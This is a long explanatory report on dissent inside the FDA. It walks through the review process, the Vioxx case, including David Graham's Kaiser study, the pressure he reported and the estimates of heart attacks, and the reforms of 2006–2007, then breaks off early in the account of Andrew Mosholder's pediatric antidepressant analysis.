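# Dissenting reviewers at the FDA: internal disagreement over drug safety and sponsors' data

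## How the FDA reviews a drug, and who can disagree with whom

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. A company that wants to market a new drug, called the sponsor, has to show the agency that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. The sponsor runs or pays for most of the trials, and the FDA's physicians, statisticians and other scientists then examine the results. Because every drug has risks, the agency approves one when it judges that the known benefits outweigh the known risks. People who have read the same evidence can disagree on that judgment, and sometimes the staff who studied the data view a drug less favorably than the managers who decide whether to approve it.

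Several such disagreements became public in 2004. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, says that critics at hearings that September faulted the FDA for taking too long to tell physicians about studies linking antidepressants to suicidal behavior in children. At a November hearing, the complaint was about the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) and evidence of heart risks that the agency had had since 2001. Supervisors had also reportedly discouraged some FDA scientists from raising safety questions.

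### From submission to signature

Most applications for new drugs go to the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (the drug center), where a team from several disciplines reviews them. FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* describes each member's role. A medical officer reviews all the clinical studies. A statistician checks whether the sponsor ran its trials according to the protocol and analysis plan, and separately analyzes safety and efficacy. Other members review the animal studies, how the drug moves through the body and how it is made, while a project manager keeps the schedule and deals with the sponsor. Since 1992 sponsors have paid fees that help fund the reviews, and the agency works to goal dates. A review usually takes about 10 to 12 months from the final submission.

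FDA's *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), from the drug center's manual, sets the order in which staff write their reviews. Each reviewer files a primary review. The team leader for that discipline signs it or, if she disagrees, writes a second review explaining the disagreement. A cross-discipline team leader then reviews the whole application, and after that the director of the review division, which handles one medical specialty, writes a review. If the decision belongs to an office director, one level higher, he adds a review explaining why he agrees or disagrees with the people below him. The FDA then sends the sponsor either an approval letter or a "complete response" letter, which lists the deficiencies that prevent approval.

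The summary review may be the most useful of these documents for a dissenter. It must include any disagreements within the review team, how the team or its managers resolved them, and the reasons for any nonconcurrence with the reviewers' conclusions. If the division director recommends against approval and the office director approves anyway, both of their reviews count as the summary review. An overruled reviewer's dissent should therefore appear in both her own review and that of the person who overruled her. However, the agency's disclosure staff prepare the file for release only after an approval, so the public can learn of the dissent this way only after the decision has gone against her.

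The file on a single drug application can contain many documents. In June 2026 Michael Davis, then acting director of the drug center, re-examined an application for the diabetes drug teplizumab. His memorandum lists two statistical reviews, a clinical review, three consults from specialists in blood cancers and viral infections, and two documents from the center's drug safety office.

### Who signs

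Davis's memorandum also sets out who holds signatory authority, the delegated power to sign an approval or a refusal. An office director in the drug center's Office of New Drugs signs for a new molecular entity, broadly a drug with an active ingredient new to the US market. A division director signs for other applications and for supplements, such as one for a new use of an approved drug. Neither the center's head nor the FDA commissioner, who runs the whole agency, is routinely involved.

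Robert Califf, commissioner under President Biden, described the custom in 2024. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots* quotes him as saying that career civil servants make "99.95%" of product decisions, and that the commissioner has no role unless an internal dissent or an appeal reaches that level. The figure sounds more like emphasis than a count. The rationale is clear, because the custom leaves the decision with officials close to the evidence and at some distance from people whom a new administration can replace.

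Appeals are the regular exception, because under the FDA drug center's policy *Equal Voice* (2025), the official who settles a formal appeal should also become the signatory authority on the matter in dispute. Under the same policy, every relevant discipline should be heard before a decision, but despite the policy's name, the decision-maker may give some disciplines more weight than others according to their relevance.

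In 2025 Vinay Prasad, whom the Trump administration had put in charge of the FDA's separate center for vaccines and other biologics, intervened in the reviews of two COVID-19 vaccines without any appeal from below. He disagreed with the career reviewers and was more worried about harm than they were. The reviewers had concluded that the data supported use of the Novavax vaccine in everyone aged 12 and over, but the approval covered only people aged 65 and over and others at higher risk. Prasad headed his memorandum on Moderna's vaccine "CENTER DIRECTOR OVERRIDE MEMO". A health department spokesperson denied that he had overruled scientists and said he had evaluated the totality of the evidence. CBS News notes that earlier heads of the center had occasionally intervened, but FDA officials called direct intervention by a commissioner or his political appointees virtually unprecedented.

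The senior posts have also changed hands quickly. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reports that at least ten people led the two main review centers between the start of 2025 and May 2026. Davis later became permanent director of the drug center, according to Boston 25 News' *FDA fills four senior roles*. On December 1, Gardner (2026) reported another temporary appointment to lead the agency in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

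### The office that approves and the office that watches

After a drug reaches the market, the Office of New Drugs still decides whether to change the label, restrict distribution or propose withdrawal. The drug safety office (the Office of Drug Safety in 2004, now the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology) studies harms that appear after approval, but it can only make recommendations on those decisions.

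GAO reported in 2006 that the Office of New Drugs had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million in fiscal 2005, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. The safety office had also gone through eight directors in ten years. The physicians in the Office of New Drugs relied on clinical trials and considered patients with a given disease and the treatments available to them. The safety office's pharmacists and epidemiologists took a population-wide view, using adverse event reports and observational studies, which follow people who take a drug in ordinary medical care.

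It is awkward for the office that approved a drug to decide whether later evidence undermines the approval. The argument for this arrangement is that withdrawing a drug can hurt patients too. The director of the Office of New Drugs told GAO that his medical staff could weigh the disease, the alternatives, and the drug's effectiveness and safety together. That is a fair reason to give them the final decision, but it does less to justify giving the safety office so little say of its own.

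In March 2004, for example, safety staff recommended that the painkiller Bextra carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, for serious skin reactions. They estimated the risk at 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs. Their division directors agreed, but the review division in the Office of New Drugs did not and asked for a further comparison. It accepted the warning about five months after the recommendation. The next year the FDA asked the sponsor to withdraw Bextra, partly because of the skin reactions. GAO found no established criteria for what action to take and when, so whoever was reviewing the data decided case by case. Opinion did not always divide by office. In the late 1990s, staff from both offices wanted stronger action on the heartburn drug Propulsid than the label changes the FDA chose.

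Later reforms gave the safety office some of the work but little of the authority. Under FDA's *Memorandum of Agreement*, which took effect in June 2008, the views of the safety office and the Office of New Drugs were to receive "equal weight" on significant safety issues, and unresolved disputes were to go to the center director. The safety office did not gain the power to approve a drug or withdraw its approval, and the agreement would lapse after a year unless renewed. By late 2009 the FDA had transferred one authority to the safety office, over a task that precedes approval. Most of the safety staff interviewed for GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) thought that the Office of New Drugs still carried more weight, although the auditors spoke to only 52 employees across both offices and did not generalize from them. Under FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly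 Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020), safety staff can lead some evaluations, including those that rest mainly on observational studies or adverse event reports. For approved brand-name drugs and biologics, directors in the Office of New Drugs or their deputies still make the final decision.

Advisory committees of outside experts and consumer representatives discuss drugs, normally in public, and give the FDA nonbinding advice. In 2005, two committees meeting jointly recommended that Bextra stay on the market, but a few months later the FDA sought its withdrawal. With limited exceptions, the FDA can decide on an application without convening a committee. In 2009, the Office of New Drugs set the agendas for 15 of the drug center's 16 committees, and the safety office set the agenda for the other. The agenda can determine whether a dissenting analysis is heard in public, and GAO found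 in 2006 that safety staff had been excluded from some meetings.

### What reviewers disagree about

Disputes over harm are about whether a drug causes an injury, how often it does, and whether a warning is enough. Trials before approval often include too few people to detect a rare injury. Adverse event reports can reveal one, but it is hard to use them to measure the size of the problem or compare similar drugs. The same limits apply to the Bextra estimate, which staff derived from reported cases and figures on the drug's use.

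Disputes over benefit are about whether a drug works, and whether it works well enough to matter. Accelerated approval makes these disputes more likely. It allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA can then require a later trial to confirm the benefit. Two reviewers can agree that a drug changes the measure but disagree about whether patients will feel better or live longer.

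Reviewers may also dispute the quality of the sponsor's data. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived drug center handbook, explains that a reviewer may reject the sponsor's choice of patients for the analysis and test the claim again on a different group. If a medical reviewer's reanalysis differs from the sponsor's result, the reviewer is likely to ask the statistician for another. Inspectors also check whether data from trial sites are acceptable. A larger trial may settle an argument about harm or benefit, but if the records are unreliable, someone has to re-examine them. In practice, disputes about data overlap with disputes about harm or benefit, since leaving out the wrong patients can hide an injury or create an apparent benefit.

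### Reading the numbers

If 20 of 1,000 patients taking a drug have a heart attack, compared with 10 of 1,000 on placebo, the risks are 2 percent and 1 percent. The relative risk is the first divided by the second, or 2. The odds ratio is the odds of a heart attack on the drug divided by the odds on placebo, (20/980) ÷ (10/990), or about 2.02. The two measures are nearly equal when events are rare but differ more when events are common. If 500 patients on the drug and 250 on placebo had heart attacks, the relative risk would still be 2, but the odds ratio would be 3.

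A confidence interval shows how uncertain such an estimate is because of chance. The usual method produces a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. In the example, the range for the relative risk runs from about 0.94 to 4.25. A value of 1 means no difference, so the result is consistent with no harm to the heart, but also with a fourfold risk. Ten times as many patients with the same rates would narrow the range to between 1.58 and 2.54. With the smaller trial, two readers can both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree, because one sees no proven harm and the other sees a possible doubling of risk.

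### Where a dissenter can go

The mildest way for a reviewer to dissent is to put the objection in writing. As a matter of policy, the FDA asks drug center staff to enter their views and supporting information in the administrative file, the official record of a decision, even if nobody disagrees. The decision-maker must add a memorandum explaining how she considered any differing opinions. A written review does not stop a decision, but later readers can check it.

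An internal appeal starts with a signed dispute statement and can take the decision to a higher official, and eventually to the commissioner. In 2006, GAO found that nobody had used the FDA's dispute procedures for disagreements over marketed drugs, and warned that staff might not see the procedures as independent enough.

A dissenter's last option is to go outside the agency, to Congress, a journal or the press, as in the rofecoxib dispute. This can create pressure that an internal memo won't, but it is also the riskiest option for the dissenter. The drug center's policy forbids retaliation against employees for expressing differing professional opinions, but the ban alone doesn't show whether retaliation happens. At the biologics center, Prasad was accused of retaliating against staff who challenged his decisions, BioSpace reports, and he left in April 2026 while under investigation for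 his workplace conduct.

### Five questions for each case

The disputes differ in their science and in their politics, but the same questions apply to each of them.

1. Did the dissenter put the objection in writing? A signed analysis in the file counts for more than a recollection of what somebody said in a meeting.
2. Did the decision-maker weigh it? The best evidence is a memorandum that answers the argument. Proof that the document reached the right desk is not enough.
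3. Did the public see it in time to matter? For a new drug that means before approval, or at least before wide use; for a marketed one, while patients could still avoid the harm.
4. Did later evidence support it? A withdrawal does not by itself prove the dissenter right, since sponsors withdraw drugs for several reasons, and a manager can make a reasonable decision on the evidence of the day that later turns out badly.
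5. What happened to the dissenter? Promotion, transfer, investigation and resignation all belong here, as does the possibility that a career simply went on as before.

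## Rofecoxib, 2004: a safety study and Senate testimony

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a type of painkiller that includes ibuprofen and naproxen. Older NSAIDs can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib and its main competitor, celecoxib (Celebrex), act more selectively on the enzyme COX-2, and their makers hoped this would make them less harmful to the stomach. Rofecoxib relieved pain no better than the drugs already on sale, so the case for using it depended on safety.

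The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Dr. Villalba, the medical officer on the application, had already written of "a theoretical concern" that patients might have more heart attacks, and said that only a larger database could settle the matter. Her words appear in *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the Senate Finance Committee's record of a November 2004 hearing. Merck had submitted data on about 5,000 patients, but only 752 had taken one of the usual doses for a year or more. The arthritis advisory committee saw the heart data before the approval. By 2004, some 20 million people had reportedly taken the drug.

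### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Merck began the VIGOR trial before rofecoxib was approved, to find out whether the drug caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, double the usual 25 mg, or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The rofecoxib group had less than half as many serious gastrointestinal events but five times the rate of heart attacks.

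Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, used these results to estimate for the Senate Finance Committee that treating 1,000 such patients with rofecoxib for a year would prevent 24 gastrointestinal events, about eight of them serious, and cause six heart attacks. Merck had excluded people with recently diagnosed heart disease and anyone taking aspirin from the trial. A later study found that 42 percent of rofecoxib users in ordinary care had a history of major cardiovascular disease, and that naproxen users had heart attacks at about eight times the rate of VIGOR's naproxen group. If the fivefold ratio also held for patients like these, rofecoxib would cause about 48 heart attacks rather than six.

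VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean either that rofecoxib harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it. Merck concluded that naproxen had protected it, much as aspirin does by keeping platelets from clumping. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, pointed to two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory impairment, in which rates of cardiovascular events were similar on rofecoxib and placebo.

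That explanation is hard to accept, because naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks to produce a fivefold difference by itself. Aspirin prevents perhaps 20 to 35 percent, according to Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford physician who had worked as a consultant for Merck. If naproxen did cut the risk by a quarter, rofecoxib at 50 mg would still have multiplied it by 3.75 compared with no treatment (5 × 0.75). Singh added that in the Alzheimer's trials almost twice as many patients had died on rofecoxib as on placebo, which the later label did not mention. The FDA didn't endorse Merck's interpretation either. Psaty testified that when Merck issued a press release on the drug's cardiovascular safety, the agency sent a warning letter that called the claim "simply incomprehensible".

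### Twenty-two months to a new label

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and took them to an advisory committee in February 2001. The label changed on April 11, 2002. Sandra Kweder, acting director of the Office of New Drugs at the time of the hearing, conceded that the delay was unusual, since such changes normally take several months at most. She told the Senate Finance Committee that her staff had spent the time gathering more data. One trial had compared a lower dose of rofecoxib with naproxen for three months in about 6,000 patients and recorded very few cardiovascular events. That was some reason to doubt that VIGOR's results applied to ordinary doses, although three months is a short time to look for heart attacks.

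Dr. Targum, a cardiology reviewer, had assessed the VIGOR data in early 2001 and wanted the heart risk listed in the label's "Warnings" section. The FDA put it in the less prominent "Precautions" section. Kweder replied that the distinction was not particularly helpful and that the agency was about to merge the two sections. The new label also advised against taking the 50 mg dose for more than five days. According to Graham, whose study is described below, doctors kept prescribing that dose as often as before.

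Singh blamed the delay on the FDA's practice of negotiating label wording with sponsors, which let a company stall if it disliked a proposal. Merck had a strong commercial reason to stall, since rofecoxib sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003. But negotiation doesn't fully explain the outcome, because the FDA chose the weaker section of the label despite a reviewer's written recommendation for a stronger warning.

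### The Kaiser study

David Graham was associate director for science in the drug safety office and had worked at the FDA for 20 years. By his own count, he had recommended the withdrawal of 12 drugs, two of which were still on the market. VIGOR had tested the 50 mg dose, but 80 to 85 percent of use was at lower doses. Graham worried that even a slight increase in risk at those doses could cause tens of thousands of heart attacks among millions of users. With his supervisors' permission and FDA money, he began a study with Kaiser Permanente, a health care organization with more than six million members in California. The study took nearly three years.

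The final version of the study appeared in the *Lancet* as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated* (Graham, Campen, Hui and colleagues, 2005). The researchers started with the records of 1,394,764 Kaiser members aged 18 to 84 who had filled at least one NSAID prescription between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 26,748 had received rofecoxib and 40,405 celecoxib. The researchers then identified 8,143 cases, people who had been hospitalized with a heart attack or had died suddenly of heart disease. For each case, they randomly selected four controls of the same age and sex, from the same part of the state, who had not had either event by the date the case did.

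Next, the researchers checked which painkiller each person had a current supply of on the date of the event. If rofecoxib caused heart attacks, its use relative to another drug should be more common among the cases than the controls. Because people on different painkillers differ in their health, the researchers adjusted the comparison with a risk score built from hospital admissions, prescriptions and other records, but Kaiser's data did not show who was obese.

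| Current painkiller | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio against celecoxib (95% interval) | Odds ratio against past NSAID use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib, over 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) | 3.00 (1.09–8.31) |
| Rofecoxib, 25 mg a day or less | 58 | 188 | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) | 1.23 (0.89–1.71) |
| Naproxen | 367 | 1,409 | 1.36 (1.06–1.75) | 1.14 (1.00–1.30) |
| Celecoxib | 126 | 491 | 1 | 0.84 (0.67–1.04) |

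In his Senate testimony, Graham gave the ratios against celecoxib as 3.7 for the high dose and 1.5 for the low dose. Before publication, he and his coauthors removed 56 cases and 1,300 controls who did not meet the enrollment criteria, but the published ratios are nearly the same.

The high-dose result rested on only 18 people, so its interval ran from a slight increase to a tenfold one. It agreed with VIGOR, though, which was a randomized trial. The low-dose result was new but less secure. The ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.47 after adjustment, because the celecoxib users had more heart disease to begin with. Compared with people whose last NSAID supply had run out more than 60 days earlier, low-dose users had a ratio of 1.23, with an interval that included 1. Naproxen users showed no sign of protection, which further weakened Merck's explanation of VIGOR.

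Other researchers also found a problem with rofecoxib. In March 2004, one group reported more heart attacks among patients taking it, at both low and high doses, than among those taking celecoxib. Graham also told the Senate Finance Committee about an unpublished study, which Merck had received by November 2003, with results virtually identical to his own.

### From the poster to the withdrawal

Graham planned to present his results on a poster at a conference in Bordeaux. On August 11, 2004, a draft went to scientists in the drug safety office and the Office of New Drugs. It concluded that high-dose rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack and sudden death, and that doctors should not prescribe it. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, called the response from the Office of New Drugs "explosive". He said managers in his own office threatened to keep him from presenting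 the work unless he changed his conclusions. One of them recommended barring the poster outright and remarked that Merck needed to know the results.

The head of the Office of New Drugs sent an email that, by Graham's account, suggested he should change his conclusions because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. What the agency planned to do about the drug had no bearing on whether the drug caused heart attacks. There was some reason for caution, since an FDA official who tells a medical conference that nobody should use a dose the FDA permits may seem to be announcing policy, but a disclaimer would have dealt with that.

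Graham gave way "to a fair degree" because he believed the data would never come out otherwise. He called four colleagues around the country to check that the new wording still conveyed the message. The FDA paid for his trip, and he presented the poster on August 24. That month the agency approved rofecoxib for children with rheumatoid arthritis.

On September 22 Graham met three people from the Office of New Drugs and two of his own supervisors. The director of the office responsible for rofecoxib asked why he had thought of studying heart attacks at all, since the FDA had already changed the label. A manager from the drug safety office called the study "a scientific rumor". Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that they also spent an hour criticizing him because his full report was not ready, although they knew he would deliver it on September 30. He later told his supervisors that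 he felt ambushed.

The next evening Merck received a call about APPROVe, a trial in which patients with a history of benign colon tumors took either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo. The rofecoxib group had about twice the risk of a heart attack or stroke, and the difference had appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck told the FDA within days and withdrew the drug on September 30, the day Graham handed in his report. Gilmartin said Graham's study had played no part in the decision, and Graham hadn't known that APPROVe existed.

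His written objection had therefore reached the people with authority over the drug before the withdrawal. They had read at least the draft poster and considered the question settled. The FDA posted his full report on its website on November 2, after the drug had been withdrawn and too late for the report to prevent any heart attacks.

### The hearing and the FDA's account

At the hearing on November 18, Graham called rofecoxib a "profound regulatory failure" and said that the FDA could not protect the country against another. He thought the treatment of his study was typical and compared it with that of his colleague Andrew Mosholder, whose managers had kept him from presenting an analysis of antidepressants in children. He argued that the office that approved a drug regarded it almost as its own child and was the greatest obstacle to dealing with its dangers.

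Kweder said this was "not the FDA I know". She told the Senate Finance Committee that a safety reviewer had worked daily with the division that approved rofecoxib, and that arthritis reviewers had belonged to the Kaiser study's initial team. After VIGOR, it was still unclear whether the usual doses were dangerous, and APPROVe gave the first clear answer from a comparison with placebo. She also said that in the Kaiser data, low-dose rofecoxib looked much like the usual doses of naproxen and of diclofenac, another NSAID. That is correct if past users are the comparison group, with ratios of 1.23 for rofecoxib, 1.14 for naproxen and 1.60 for diclofenac.

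She credited the FDA's vigilance for the long-term trials that led to the withdrawal. Senator John Breaux pointed out that neither VIGOR nor APPROVe had been about the heart. Gilmartin's testimony partly supports her, because he said Merck had discussed with the FDA a plan to analyze cardiovascular events across three placebo-controlled trials, including APPROVe.

Her description of the poster is harder to reconcile with Graham's account. She said its findings did not appear to differ from those of earlier studies. If so, it is unclear why managers needed its conclusions changed. No senator asked her about the email or the "scientific rumor" remark, and she didn't bring them up. Graham's own testimony therefore remains the strongest evidence about the pressure on him, and she neither confirmed nor rebutted it in detail.

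Graham and FDA managers also disagreed over whether he could publish the study without clearance. The *Lancet* had accepted a paper on it after peer review, but managers in the drug safety office had not cleared it. In October, when Senator Charles Grassley accused the FDA of silencing Graham, Steven Galson, acting head of the drug center, called the charge "baloney". KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that Galson said the study was going through the same review as any other research on a major safety issue. Mother Jones reports that Lester Crawford, the acting commissioner, criticized Graham for evading the agency's "long-established peer review and clearance process". Graham replied at the hearing that the FDA had two inconsistent rules, one that set a two-week limit for clearance and another that let an author submit a paper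 without clearance if he added a disclaimer. He said that when he asked what authority stopped him, a manager who had consulted the center's lawyer could only ask him to hold off.

Galson also contacted Richard Horton, the editor of the *Lancet*, and questioned the integrity of Graham's data. Mother Jones says this suspicion proved baseless. *Crisis deepens at the US Food and Drug Administration* (Lenzer, 2004) reports Horton's response that the intervention was "very unusual indeed" and seemed meant to delay or stop publication. The FDA later allowed publication, as KFF Health News reports in *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*, and the paper appeared online on January 25, 2005.

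Graham feared he would be fired, and in October he had sought advice from the Government Accountability Project, a private group that defends whistleblowers. Several weeks later its legal director, Tom Devine, received anonymous calls attacking Graham's research. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* says that Devine was "100% positive" that FDA managers had made the calls, based on the telephone numbers and the detail of the arguments. On November 26 the FDA acknowledged that an employee had contacted the group but said it had not known about the contact beforehand. Lenzer describes the caller as a senior management official, while Devine said that more than one manager had called.

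Grassley also suspected the FDA of cooperating with Merck. Minutes of an October 2004 call between the company and the agency included the item "Merck will critique the Graham paper in a teleconference with the Agency." Kweder, who had not been involved, said that Merck's scientific assessment would be of interest. That is reasonable, although Graham's paper was still unpublished. In July 2006, Grassley asked the health department's inspector general to investigate whether FDA employees had worked with Merck to discredit Graham (Grassley, *Grassley Requests Investigation of FDA for Conspiring Against Scientist*, 2006). *Senator Accuses FDA of Working to Discredit Vioxx Whistleblower* (FDAnews, 2006) reports that he claimed to have evidence of a meeting about how to undermine Graham.

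Graham kept his job. *Why PLoS Sponsored a Roundtable of Medical Whistleblowers* (*PLoS Medicine*, 2005) still listed him as associate director in the drug safety office. When questioned at the hearing, he had named five other drugs that he said needed close scrutiny: Meridia, Crestor, Accutane, Bextra and Serevent. Kweder saw no reason to single them out. Bextra left the market in 2005 and Meridia in 2010, both over safety, while Crestor became one of the most widely used cholesterol drugs.

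### How many heart attacks?

In his report on the FDA website, Graham estimated that rofecoxib had caused nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. At the hearing he called that figure extremely conservative and gave a range of 88,000 to 139,000, of which 30 to 40 percent were probably fatal. For the new range, he had replaced the Kaiser ratios with those from VIGOR and APPROVe and applied them to everyone who had taken the drug over five years. He described the calculation as mathematics on a spreadsheet but did not set out the other inputs.

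The calculation requires the time people spent on the drug, the rate of heart attacks they would have had without it, and the relative risk.

Excess cases = person-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

A rough calculation with figures from the hearing and the Kaiser study shows how the estimate depends on its inputs. About two million people were taking rofecoxib when Merck withdrew it. If the same number had taken it throughout the five years, that would be 10 million person-years, split here into 8 million at low doses and 2 million at high doses. The Kaiser group had about 3.5 serious events per 1,000 person-years (8,143 in 2.3 million). At that rate, 28,000 people on low doses and 7,000 on high doses would have had an event anyway. Doubling the risk at low doses, as in APPROVe, adds 28,000 cases. Multiplying it by five at high doses, as in VIGOR, adds four times 7,000,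 or another 28,000, for a total of 56,000 additional cases.

The background rate would have to rise to 5.5 per 1,000 to reach 88,000, and to about 8.7 per 1,000 to reach 139,000. Neither rate is absurd, since the Kaiser controls on rofecoxib were 72 years old on average, compared with 66 for past NSAID users, and many rofecoxib users already had heart disease.

The relative risks are the weaker part. Using the ratios from Graham's testimony (1.5 and 3.7) instead of those from the trials lowers the total from 56,000 to about 33,000, which is close to his first estimate. With past NSAID users as the comparison group, the ratios are 1.23 and 3.0 and the total is about 20,000. The interval around the published low-dose ratio of 1.47 is so wide that the low-dose share alone could be anywhere from zero to 33,000.

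Applying the trial results to all users requires further assumptions. VIGOR's ratio compares rofecoxib with naproxen, so if naproxen protected the heart a little, the true ratio was lower. APPROVe's patients took 25 mg every day, but the FDA had also approved rofecoxib for acute pain and menstrual cramps, which people treat for only a few days at a time. If low doses did no harm before 18 months, and only a quarter of low-dose use came after that point, the low-dose excess in the rough calculation would fall from 28,000 to 7,000. Singh rejected the claim that the first 18 months were safe, because the groups in VIGOR had begun to diverge after about six weeks. Psaty thought the available data could not show when the risk began.

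When Senator Orrin Hatch asked Kweder about the estimate, she told the Senate Finance Committee that "these are not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model, and that VIGOR's two groups had equal death rates. Nobody could have counted the victims, because a heart attack caused by rofecoxib looks like any other, so a national number can only come from a model. A useful objection would have to say which of the model's inputs were wrong, and Kweder's did not. Galson called the estimates "irresponsible" and "junk science", according to KFF Health News, but Graham and colleagues published a revised range of 88,000 to 140,000 in the peer-reviewed paper. A total in the tens of thousands seems likely. The upper end is right only if the trial ratios also hold for people who took small doses or took the drug only briefly.

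### How much proof of harm?

Graham's broadest complaint was about the standard of evidence. The FDA usually approves a drug only when a statistical test gives 95 percent certainty that it works, which protects patients from useless medicines. Graham argued that the drug center protects drugs by applying the same standard to harm, treating a drug as safe until somebody shows with 95 percent certainty that it isn't. He told the senators that, by the center's reasoning, a pistol with bullets in 90 of its 100 chambers is not loaded, because the chance that it will fire is only 90 percent.

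The pistol image is misleading because it confuses the confidence level of a test with the probability that a drug is harmful. A 95 percent test limits false alarms. If a drug is harmless, only about 5 in 100 trials will show a difference large enough to pass. A result at the 90 percent level does not mean that the drug has a 90 percent chance of being dangerous. The probability may be much lower if nobody had reason to expect the side effect, and higher if pharmacologists had predicted it, as they had with rofecoxib.

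Graham was right that such a test can miss real harms. If a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack from 1 to 2 percent, as in the earlier example, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group will fail the 95 percent test more than half the time. Larger trials would solve this, but Graham said that usually nobody does them. His own low-dose result is an example of the problem. Its interval of 0.99 to 2.17 just includes 1, so a strict reader would say that he had not proved harm. But the interval also includes a doubling of risk, which is roughly what APPROVe found.

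A looser standard has drawbacks too. A reviewer who checks 20 unrelated side effects of a harmless drug can expect one false alarm at the 95 percent level and four at the 80 percent level. Some would lead to restrictions on drugs that help people. Singh and his colleagues had estimated 16,500 deaths a year from stomach bleeding on NSAIDs, and Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that rofecoxib was the only NSAID with a clear safety benefit for the stomach. Observational studies can also mislead. Gilmartin reminded the senators that for years such studies had suggested hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, until controlled trials suggested the opposite.

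It makes more sense for the proof required to depend on what action the FDA is considering and what other drugs are available. A mistaken warning on a label does less damage than a mistaken withdrawal. By Singh's count, about 30 other painkillers were available. With that many alternatives, the FDA could fairly have asked Merck to rule out a doubling of heart attacks instead of waiting for its own safety office to prove one.

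Still, the 95 percent rule explains little of what went wrong here. VIGOR's high-dose result was statistically clear. The argument was over whether naproxen accounted for it and whether it applied to lower doses, and no statistical threshold could have settled either question. Graham's high-dose result also met the 95 percent standard, and that was the conclusion his managers wanted him to change.

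### The reviews of 2006 and the law of 2007

At the hearing, Kweder announced that the FDA would sponsor a study of drug safety by the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, and would start a formal program for handling differences of professional opinion. The Government Accountability Office was already examining how the agency had handled Mosholder's work, and it extended the inquiry to rofecoxib, according to KFF Health News.

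In March 2006, GAO described the safety office's weak position and recommended that the FDA track safety problems systematically, finish a policy for making decisions about them, improve its procedure for handling disputes, and clarify the safety office's role in advisory committees. It also suggested that Congress consider giving the FDA more power to require studies after approval.

The Institute of Medicine's committee, which included Psaty, published *The Future of Drug Safety* in September 2006. It proposed that the Office of New Drugs and the safety office share authority over safety actions after approval. This would have addressed Graham's central complaint, though he, Psaty and Singh had wanted the FDA's safety staff to be independent of the Office of New Drugs. The committee also called for a fixed six-year term for the commissioner, a symbol on the labels of new drugs for their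 first two years, and another review of the evidence on each new molecular entity within five years of approval.

In September 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which gave the FDA the power to order a sponsor to run a study or clinical trial after approval to assess a serious risk. The agency must first find that adverse event reports and routine surveillance would not be enough. Before ordering a trial, it must also find that a less burdensome study would be inadequate. The FDA can also order label changes. After it notifies a sponsor of new safety information, the sponsor has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. Discussions normally last no more than another 30 days, and the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order. Sponsors that violate either kind of order can be fined. The act also contains a rule on publishing the agency's reviews.

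Under that timetable, Merck could have delayed the VIGOR warning for about three months. After the trial, the FDA could also have required a study designed to measure heart attacks at ordinary doses, instead of relying on trials about colon tumors and Alzheimer's disease. But the timetable starts only when the agency decides that a label needs to change, and in the summer of 2004 the managers responsible for rofecoxib thought its label did not. Congress did not adopt the proposal for joint authority, so a safety reviewer who wanted the FDA to use its new powers still had to persuade the Office of New Drugs.

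## Antidepressants in children, 2003–2004: a reviewer kept from presenting his analysis

Andrew Mosholder, whose treatment by the FDA Graham compared with his own before the Senate, was a child psychiatrist in the drug safety office. Until about the start of 2003 he had worked in the neuropharmacology division, which handled psychiatric drugs within the Office of New Drugs. There he reviewed trials of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in children and noticed that the sponsor, GlaxoSmithKline, had classified some suicidal thoughts and behavior as "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods. The division asked the company to explain. In May 2003 the company sent a new analysis, which found suicidal thoughts and behavior were more common on paroxetine than on placebo.

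Russell Katz, the division's director, wanted Mosholder to examine the data even though Mosholder had changed offices. Katz's email of June 2 appears in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2005), the record of a September 2004 hearing. He called the company's explanation "a feeble attempt to dismiss the finding" and planned to check whether other sponsors had hidden similar events through the way they coded them. The division had therefore chosen Mosholder for the job and was suspicious of the sponsors from the start, but it later took him off the agenda.

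### Pooling the sponsors' trials

Most of the pediatric trials had recorded too few suicidal events to show much on their own. In July 2003 the division asked the sponsors of eight other antidepressants to repeat GlaxoSmithKline's search. Each sponsor was to search its records for fragments such as "suic" and "overdos", discard false matches (a search for "cut" also finds "acute"), and read the narratives of all serious events. The people doing this work were not supposed to know which patients had taken the drug.

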